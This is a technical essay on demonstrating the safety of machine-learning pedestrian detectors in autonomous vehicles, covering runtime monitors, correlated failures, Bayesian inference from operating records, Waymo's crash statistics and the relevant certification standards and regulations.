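A monitor can use a hand-written rule instead of a trained model. Yang and Wang wrote one for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator: when the detector labels something within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. A program checked the rule during each run, using less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people, the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true rate could still be as high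 as 3.6%.

Catching 29 of 31 failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The rule also works only if the detector notices the person at least once. In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled the person as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue", but a monitor cannot check this on the road because it does not have the true label.

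A separate sensor can provide some of that missing information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the settings. The distance at which detection is certain determines the maximum safe speed. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.2 metres, the shuttle could count on detecting a person lying down, 0.3 metres high, only within 5 metres, which is soon enough at 10 km/h but too late at 20.

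Bansal and colleagues imitated missed obstacles by replaying actions recorded from a driving network on an empty road. With an obstacle in the lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs without the laser monitor and never crashed with it. With an obstacle in the next lane, the monitor stopped the car needlessly so often that the car finished only 1 of 10 routes. The car finished 7 when the monitor also used the lane markings detected by the network to judge which obstacles mattered.

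The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person stepping in front of the shuttle. The improved version also relies on correct lane markings from the network it supervises. Bansal and colleagues treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, but both outputs come from one end-to-end model, and glare could disrupt both. According to their analysis, using the lane markings increases the risk when lane and obstacle detection both fail.

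Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions and tolerant enough to avoid needless stops all at once. A simple laser monitor may brake for heavy snow, yet ignore a motorcycle that reflects too few laser points. Software that can tell snowflakes from obstacles avoids these errors but is hard to verify. They propose that the main software select laser readings that show a clear path, each signed by the sensor to prevent forgery. The monitor then only has to check that the readings cover the path densely enough.

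### Why the detector and monitor fail together

The calculation for the shuttle depends on a conditional probability:

P(braking failure) = P(dangerous detector error) · P(monitor misses it, given that error)

A laser-based monitor might miss only 2% of all people but 40% of those the shuttle's camera misses, because dark clothing also reflects little laser light and a parked van blocks both sensors. If the camera misses 1 in 1,000 people, both sensors miss 1 in 2,500. Multiplying the camera's miss rate by 2% instead gives 1 in 50,000, which makes the shuttle look twenty times safer than it is.

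A learned component and its monitor are more likely to fail together if they share training data, sensors or computers. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 requires the two to be sufficiently independent, and requires an analysis of causes that could disable both. Timing is one such cause, and *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) allows for both programs missing their deadlines on the same image.

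A monitor can also do worse in the field because its designers tuned it on different failures. For one kind of calibrated monitor, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the limit

P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

where *δ* is the chosen miss rate, *N* is the number of recorded faults used for calibration, and *TV* measures how much faults in use differ from those recordings, from 0 for no difference to 1. With *δ* = 0.05 and 19 recorded faults, the limit is 10% if nothing has changed. If *TV* is 0.3, perhaps because the team calibrated on fog and the campus has more people in dark coats, the limit rises to 40%.

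Measuring the miss rate takes many real failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which 100,000 images contain about 200 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 85. That is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the result only supports a claim that the monitor catches about 30%. To show with 95% confidence that its monitor misses at most 10% of detector failures, the shuttle team needs to observe 29 failures and the monitor must catch them all. At 1 failure per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 29,000 encounters, nearly as many as the shortest test of the whole shuttle. Realistic staged failures, like those used to test the oracle, are quicker to collect.

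The team might hope to measure the monitor once and then keep improving the detector. Terrosi and colleagues call this shortcut "illusory". They trained a driving network in stages, recorded its simulated crashes, and replayed them with a laser-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. Improving the network sometimes made the monitor less effective, and they warn that it can even make the whole vehicle less safe. An invented example for the shuttle shows how:

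| Per 10,000 encounters | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in fog, all caught by the monitor | 9 | 1 |
| Errors with dark coats, all missed by the monitor | 1 | 2 |
| Share of errors the monitor misses | 10% | 67% |
| Braking failures | 1 | 2 |

The retrained detector makes less than a third as many dangerous errors, but the shuttle fails twice as often. The team therefore has to test the detector and the monitor together after every retraining.

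### The cost of false alarms

As Bensalem and colleagues point out, a monitor that rejects every output makes a network safe but useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains, and the loss of service the monitor causes. Over 10,000 encounters, a monitor that misses 10% of the shuttle's dangerous detector errors prevents 9 braking failures and leaves 1.

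At four encounters an hour, those 10,000 encounters take 2,500 hours, or 3 million three-second periods. A monitor with SelfOracle's lower false-alarm rate in normal driving, 0.2%, would stop the shuttle unnecessarily about 6,000 times. If 1 hard stop in 10,000 injured a standing passenger, these stops would cause 0.6 injuries on average. The 9 failures the monitor prevented would have caused 0.09, since the target assumes that 1 braking failure in 100 injures someone. The monitor would therefore meet the braking target but cause more injuries than it prevented, though injuries from falls might be less severe.

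The shuttle's limit on needless braking, less than once per 500 kilometres, allows fewer than one hard false stop per 30,000 three-second periods at full speed. Even at that limit, the supervisor would raise 100 false alarms for every 9 correct ones. Published precision figures are higher because failures are far more common in experiments than they would be on a campus. Stopping gently would reduce injuries, but passengers would still lose time.

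### Noticing changed conditions

A monitor can also show that the shuttle's surroundings have changed since its tests. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that safety authorities such as EASA, the European aviation regulator, stress the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. Some conditions, such as light, rain and fog, are easy to measure directly. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine these three measurements into a running estimate of how reliable a self-parking car's detector is. They also learn limits for these conditions from simulated drives. Such limits need checking. If fog means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in their paper, one learned rule accepts heavy rain when visibility is poor but rejects it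 when the air is clearer.

Many changes in the input data are harmless. A new row of trees, for example, might alter every camera image without making anyone harder to see. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises common methods for ignoring how much a change affects performance, which leads to false alarms.

The rarer the event, the longer a change takes to notice. The table gives the data needed for about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, if the team knows the old rate exactly and tests once:

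| What doubles | Encounters needed | Time for one shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Night encounters, from 10% to 20% | about 70 | 1.5 days |
| Encounters with a monitor alarm, from 1% to 2% | about 850 | 18 days |
| Dangerous detector errors, from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | about 8,500 | 6 months |
| Braking failures, from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | about 85,000 | nearly 5 years |

The team can therefore notice a change in the mix of day and night encounters long before it can measure the effect on braking. A rise in the monitor's alarms is also an early warning, but it cannot reveal errors the monitor misses.

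A gradual rise in the failure rate is even harder to notice. One shuttle has about 17,500 encounters a year. If its failure rate climbed steadily from 1 to 2 per 10,000 over the year, it would have 2.6 braking failures on average instead of 1.8. The operator might not learn of them all, because most people step aside and both the detector and the monitor may have failed to record that anyone was there.

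## Drawing conclusions from operating records

Once the hypothetical shuttle carries passengers, it meets people by day and night in the real proportions, which the team previously had to estimate and imitate. Its operating record can therefore support or undermine the claim of fewer than 1 braking failure per 10,000 encounters. The team has to combine this record with its earlier beliefs about the failure rate and decide how much of the record still applies each time the software changes.

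### Updating a belief after a year of service

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the observed record, then divides each product by the sum of the products. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

Suppose an assessor thinks the shuttle is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 encounters or twice in 10,000. One shuttle has about 17,500 encounters a year. The better shuttle would complete them without a failure 84% of the time and the worse one 3% of the time. After a failure-free year, the probability that this is the better shuttle is

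0.5 · 0.84 / (0.5 · 0.84 + 0.5 · 0.03) = 0.97

If the shuttle fails once during the year, the probability that it is the better one is only 58%, because a single failure is almost as likely with the worse shuttle (11%) as with the better one (15%).

A failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so a complete prior has to cover that whole range. Few assessors can justify that much detail. In their 2020 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions. When the record contains few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

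### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the claimed limit *p*. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a failure-free record, this prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* trials without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

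C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

By the RAND study's calculation, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Under this formula, the distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of that.

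For the shuttle, with an engineering goal of 1 failure per million encounters, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the shuttle meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% needs no operating record, so the prior deserves as much scrutiny as the record. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulation, experience with similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Supporting the 90% figure by testing alone would take about 2.3 million encounters without a failure. An earlier paper on the method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), acknowledged that the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs. The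 shuttle team would probably struggle to find such evidence for a learned detector whose monitor tends to fail in the same conditions as the detector.

The worst-case prior also depends on the question, because the prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the first prior to calculate the expected failure rate makes the result too optimistic. They also advise against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from a test vehicle, though they consider such trends useful for planning.

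### After a failure

A single failure can eliminate the reduction in required mileage. The formula then has to include the probability that an acceptable system would have failed once. In the worst case, an acceptable system has the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because such a system is the least likely to have produced the failure. Zhao and colleagues set that lower limit at one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles. With 90% prior confidence and one death, their method requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the fleet is as safe as human drivers, compared with about 435 million for a classical test that allows one death.

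The same happens to the shuttle. If the lowest possible failure rate is 1 in a billion, a single failure raises the number of encounters required from 7,500 to about 122,600, well above the 47,400 required by the classical plan that allows one failure. If the assessor can rule out failure rates below 1 in 10 million, the number falls to about 76,600. Evidence that rules out extremely low failure rates therefore reduces the testing needed after a failure.

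This result is harsh, but such an early failure is a good reason to be suspicious. If the shuttle failed only once in a million encounters, the chance of a failure in the first 7,500 would be less than 1%. Before calculating how many more encounters the shuttle needs, the assessor should therefore ask whether the 90% figure was justified.

### Records that omit the type of failure

A record can also mislead because it contains too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a runtime monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. In the example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, with 2 false alarms and 2 misses. If the record gave only the total of four errors, an assessor could reach a much more favourable conclusion than if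 it listed false alarms and misses separately.

Suppose the limit is 1 error of either type per 10,000 decisions, or 5 in 50,000. An invented comparison of two possible monitors shows the problem:

| In 50,000 decisions | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on average | 3.995 | 5 |
| Misses on average | 0.005 | 5 |
| Meets the limit | Yes | No |
| Chance of exactly four errors | 20% | 2% |
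| Chance of 2 false alarms and 2 misses | 0.0002% | 0.7% |

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the total of four errors gives a 91% probability that the monitor is A. The full record reduces that probability to about 1 in 4,000, because A would hardly ever miss twice.

Taking the worst case does not solve this. When the record gives only a total, four false alarms from monitor A would explain it, so the fact that A almost never misses does not count against that explanation. The calculation finds the worst case given the total, which can be much better than the worst case given the full record.

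Salako and Muhammad found no difference between the two kinds of record when there were no failures. After one failure, the result depended on the assessor's prior knowledge. If the assessor couldn't rule out the possibility that an acceptable monitor never makes one of the two types of error, worst-case confidence fell to zero and no number of later successes could restore it. If the assessor could set a lower limit on the rate of each type, confidence could recover, but in one extreme case this took about 1,000 times as many further successes as the assessor would expect from the less detailed record.

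When the records don't show whether each error was a false alarm or a miss, one proposal is to repeat the calculation for every possible split and use the lowest result. Four errors have five possible splits, from four false alarms to four misses. This method is safe but may leave little confidence, so recording each error's type from the start is much better.

To label a monitor's intervention as correct or mistaken, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, since a safe stop doesn't prove that stopping was necessary. Misses are harder to label because they may leave no trace. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct, which an operator would have to check separately.

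### When successes come in runs

The calculations so far treat each encounter as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for cases where a success or failure can make another of the same kind more likely. This could happen if a vehicle stays in easy conditions for a long time, then enters conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

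Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the shuttle fails no more than once in 100,000 encounters, and has a 1% suspicion that results come in runs. Their model then gives the following worst-case confidence that the shuttle meets its target of 1 in 10,000:

| Encounters without a failure | If all encounters are independent | With 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 98% | 96% |
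| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

Confidence eventually falls as a failure-free record grows. A shuttle that fails once in 100,000 encounters has less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 without a failure. An unreliable shuttle, however, would almost certainly produce such a record if all the encounters were easy or the oracle missed the failures.

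The worst case behind these figures is extreme, with a system that keeps repeating its first outcome, whether success or failure. An operator would notice a shuttle that failed in every encounter. Even so, a team with no recorded failures should stage some and check that the oracle still detects them.

Isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than no failures, because they are evidence against long runs of identical results. Clustered failures require more testing than the same number spread out. Salako and Zhao also show that confidence levels off instead of falling if the system might be free of faults, as a simple nuclear protection system might be.

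### What remains after a software change

The strict approach is to restart the count after every retraining. Zhao and colleagues offer an alternative if the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed exactly the failure-free distance its claim required. The table shows how much more the new version needs, starting from the same 90% prior confidence in the old one:

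| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death (human-level claim) | Further failure-free shuttle encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 2,100 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 19,300 |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old one needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal but has only the comparison for the new one. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just above the limit. More evidence about the old version would not rule that out.

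Confidence of 99% would be hard to justify after ordinary retraining. In the traffic-sign experiment by Vekariya and colleagues, retraining increased errors on the original images by a factor of 7 to 11. That confidence would be easier to justify if the team kept the old detector and added a second one that could also trigger the brake. The shuttle would still brake whenever it did before, so braking failures should not increase, though needless stops might.

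The place or season can also change while the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle tested in winter and then used in summer, when difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

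Even when the old results no longer count, the team can still use the old recordings. It can run the retrained detector on a year of recorded encounters and examine every case in which the new version missed a person the old one found. This offline test cannot establish a braking failure rate, and it works only with recordings the team kept out of training, but it could reveal a serious loss of performance within a day.

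### Expanding in stages

An operator can also limit the harm from a mistaken claim by starting with few vehicles and adding more as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe one such method, confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. The operator can then set the size of that stage to keep the risk acceptable.

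Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the shuttle's failures are too rare to matter over the next few stages, and has no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. The chance of completing the first stage without a failure is then at least 90%. After any number of failure-free encounters, the worst-case chance of completing the same number again is about 97%. This is higher than 90% because a shuttle that fails often would probably have failed already, while one that fails only occasionally may well get through the next stage too.

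If each stage doubles the total number of encounters, the shuttle could go from 1,000 to 32,000 in five stages. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000 encounters, it would probably fail in one of the early stages. At that rate, a fleet that started with 32,000 encounters could have about 32 failures before anyone had analysed the data. The calculation assumes the same software throughout, so if the software is updated between stages, the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

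Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, expanded in steps as California approved it for four successive permit programmes between July 2019 and August 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses company figures, which show 0.3 million driverless miles in 2021, 0.5 million in 2022, 9.1 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. Mileage much more than doubled in 2023, so the driverless record alone could not have justified that increase under the rule above.

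### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
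| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | about 182 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | about 3 |

The reduction in serious crashes has been stable as the record has grown, at 92% after 170 million miles in an earlier update and 94% after 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

The cars had three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If crashes are independent and their rate is constant, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. The true reduction could therefore be between 85% and 99%, treating the human rate as exact. Waymo uses the same kind of Poisson method to calculate its intervals for crash rates. The independence assumption matters because the cars share software, so a faulty update could affect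 them all at once.

Crash totals can mislead unless they are compared with miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, but that the rate per mile had fallen.

### An independent count

Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. Companies must report even minor incidents involving automated vehicles, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. To account for this difference, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

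These 64 crashes happened over 49.957 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The interval for the 64 crashes contains every long-run average for which 64 would not be surprisingly high or low. If the average were 49.3, there would be a 2.5% chance of 64 or more crashes, and if it were 81.7, there would be a 2.5% chance of 64 or fewer. Dividing by the distance gives

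49.3 / 49.957 = 0.99 and 81.7 / 49.957 = 1.64 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was therefore 60% to 76% lower than the human rate, if chance variation is the only source of error. Teoh and colleagues give almost the same interval.

The results varied between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower |
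| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3% or 4% higher |

The paper gives 3% for Austin, while IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. The difference is due to rounding and doesn't matter, because two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there.

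The human drivers in the overall comparison divided their miles among the four cities differently than Waymo did. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall figure only from 68% to 67%.

Deciding which crashes to count matters much more. With only the 25 crashes marked "yes", Waymo's crash rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. With all 372 driverless crashes in the final sample, it would be 83% higher than the rate of police-reported human crashes. The second comparison is unfair because most of those incidents were too minor for people to report, but it shows why the interval of 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance, understates the real uncertainty. The study also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

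### Which human drivers to compare with

The two sources use very different human benchmarks. Waymo sets the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.49. For San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for San Francisco covers a much wider area, including Oakland.

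Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, because a taxi in central San Francisco faces more danger than a car in a quiet suburb, but they account for much of its apparent advantage. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below its adjusted benchmark but only 55% below the IIHS benchmark, or 69% below it after the same correction for unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the result more than chance variation does, though Waymo has the lower rate in each of these comparisons.

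Other differences are harder to correct. Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage data are not broken down by hour, so neither comparison adjusts for time of day. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo also drives more at night, the comparison is biased against Waymo. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's figures also leave out motorways, where its mileage is still small.

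Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures because they have nobody inside to be hurt. Of its 64 cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that the company's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are also 82% less common.

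The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

### Reporting rules, remote staff and new software

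On 16 June 2025, new damage thresholds brought the federal reporting rules closer to those for police reports, and Waymo (2025) had to adapt its published data. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could therefore be due to the new thresholds. Crashes with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag must still be reported, so those counts are more comparable over time. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. There are only about three confirmed cases, so two more would noticeably change the rate.

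Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations. The crash rates are still valid evidence about the service as a whole, which includes both the cars and the staff, but they would be weaker evidence about a service with fewer staff per car or slower responses. The federal data for 2021 to 2024 do not distinguish between staff who give advice and staff who control a vehicle directly.

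The 271.3 million miles also combine many software versions. Waymo says that recent miles make up most of the total, that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for statistical comparisons, and that it assesses each new release separately before use. The total is good evidence that the company has released software that crashes less often than human drivers, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

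Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over that distance, while Waymo's average rate implies 0.6. If a single version of the system had driven all those miles, the quarter's record could show that it was much safer than human drivers in this respect, but not whether serious crashes had doubled since the previous version, from 0.6 to 1.1 on average. Injury crashes are more common, so a doubling from 34 to 67 would be obvious, but a rise of a fifth could still be due to chance.

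### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove. A fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

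Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the IIHS benchmark rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower if it had been involved in none or one, but not if it had been involved in three, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Whether the distance is enough therefore depends on the number of fatal crashes as well as on the benchmark.

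The distance is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but reaching it would satisfy RAND's test only if there had been no deaths. The 82% reduction in injury crashes does not establish the fatality rate either.

### Operators that do not publish their mileage

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its study did not publish their driverless mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 50 crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Zoox had 10. Zoox's crash rate would be more than twice that of human drivers if it had driven 1 million miles, but about a quarter of theirs if it had driven 10 million. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, after the study period. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised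 operation.

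## Seeking approval from regulators and certifiers

Before the hypothetical shuttle carries passengers, someone has to take responsibility for declaring it safe enough. In Europe, an authority examines and approves each new type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can step in if a defect appears later. Under either system, the team needs evidence that outsiders will accept, but the older standards describe evidence for handwritten software.

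### What certifiers of hand-written software look for

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, and DO-178C is the main one for software on aircraft. Both require more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for software, although ISO 26262 limits the rate of random hardware failures. Both rely instead on the assumption that careful, documented development leaves few faults in software.

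DO-178C requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to a requirement. In the earlier train-door example, a reviewer could start from the rule about 5 km/h and find the line with the wrong number. A reviewer who starts from "detect people in wheelchairs" will find no such line in the shuttle's detector, because training spreads that ability over millions of weights. The team could instead trace the requirement to training images and tests. This would show that the team had considered wheelchair users, but not that the training had worked.

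For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the shuttle's hand-written code brakes if the detector reports a person and the distance is below 9 metres. Three tests are enough: a person at 8 metres, a person at 12 metres, and a cardboard box at 8 metres. The shuttle should brake only in the first. An engineer who has read the code then has good reason to expect the right result at 7 metres too. The detector has no readable conditions like these, so engineers can test all of its code without learning whether it will detect someone crouching at dusk.

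Repeatable behaviour is easier to provide, because the team can freeze a trained network and submit it for approval. However, every retraining then requires new evidence, and if the network kept learning on the road, the certifier would never have examined the version in use.

In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reported from workshops with Swedish car engineers that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, and that techniques such as code review and structural coverage do not carry over to them. Borg and colleagues also noted that the standard already exempts model-based development from some of its requirements, which could be a precedent for learned components. But a team exempted from a requirement would still need other evidence in its place.

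### Newer standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without one. ISO 21448 lets developers set their own acceptance criteria and validation targets, which can include failure rates. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components, as Salako and Muhammad explain. It requires developers to write safety requirements for the component, show that their data are suitable and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses for early guidance, and not yet a full international standard.

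UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists hazards and weaknesses that the case must address, but it sets no pass mark. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) see this approach as part of a wider trend for new technologies, in which certifiers state the outcome they want and let developers choose how to demonstrate it.

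In aviation, EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It replaces code tracing with "learning assurance", in which engineers show that the training data represent the operating conditions, that the trained model works on new data and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, the bodies that write many aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. EASA and the draft standard both set stricter requirements for aircraft functions that could do more harm.

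### The UN regulation and European law

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety case that draws on simulation, track tests and road tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must run an audited safety management system, record safety-relevant data and keep reporting on performance after release.

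The forum adopted the same rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the regulations database GlobalAutoRegs. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals. The other form, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template. The United States, China and Canada voted for it, but each country decides separately whether to make it law. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, whereas UN News had given a date about a month after adoption.

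Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. One of the draft's general requirements was that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No test of finite length can demonstrate that, so the authority still has to judge how much risk is reasonable. The comparison with a careful driver does not provide a numerical limit either, because crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers.

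The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, suggest a limit of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the 3/*p* rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A manufacturer cannot cover that distance before release, so it has to rely on other evidence. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the regulation gives accident statistics as its example, and finds it unclear how developers should handle other aspects of safety.

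The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But vehicles and aircraft are still approved under their own laws, and the Act's requirements will apply to them only when the EU takes those requirements into account in later rules for those sectors.

| Instrument | Main demand | Failure rate | Status |
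|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Process | None for software | Second edition, 2018 |
| DO-178C | Process | None for software | Published in 2011 |
| ISO 21448 | Argument and targets | The developer chooses | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process and argument | The developer chooses | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Argument | The developer chooses | Third edition, 2023 |
| EASA, SAE and EUROCAE work | Process | Depends on the aircraft function | EASA guidance in 2024 and proposed rules in 2025; joint standard in draft in 2025 |
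| UN Regulation No. 185 | Process and argument | None; comparison with a careful driver | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Process, argument and tests | 1 death per 10 million hours, as a guide | In force since 2022 |
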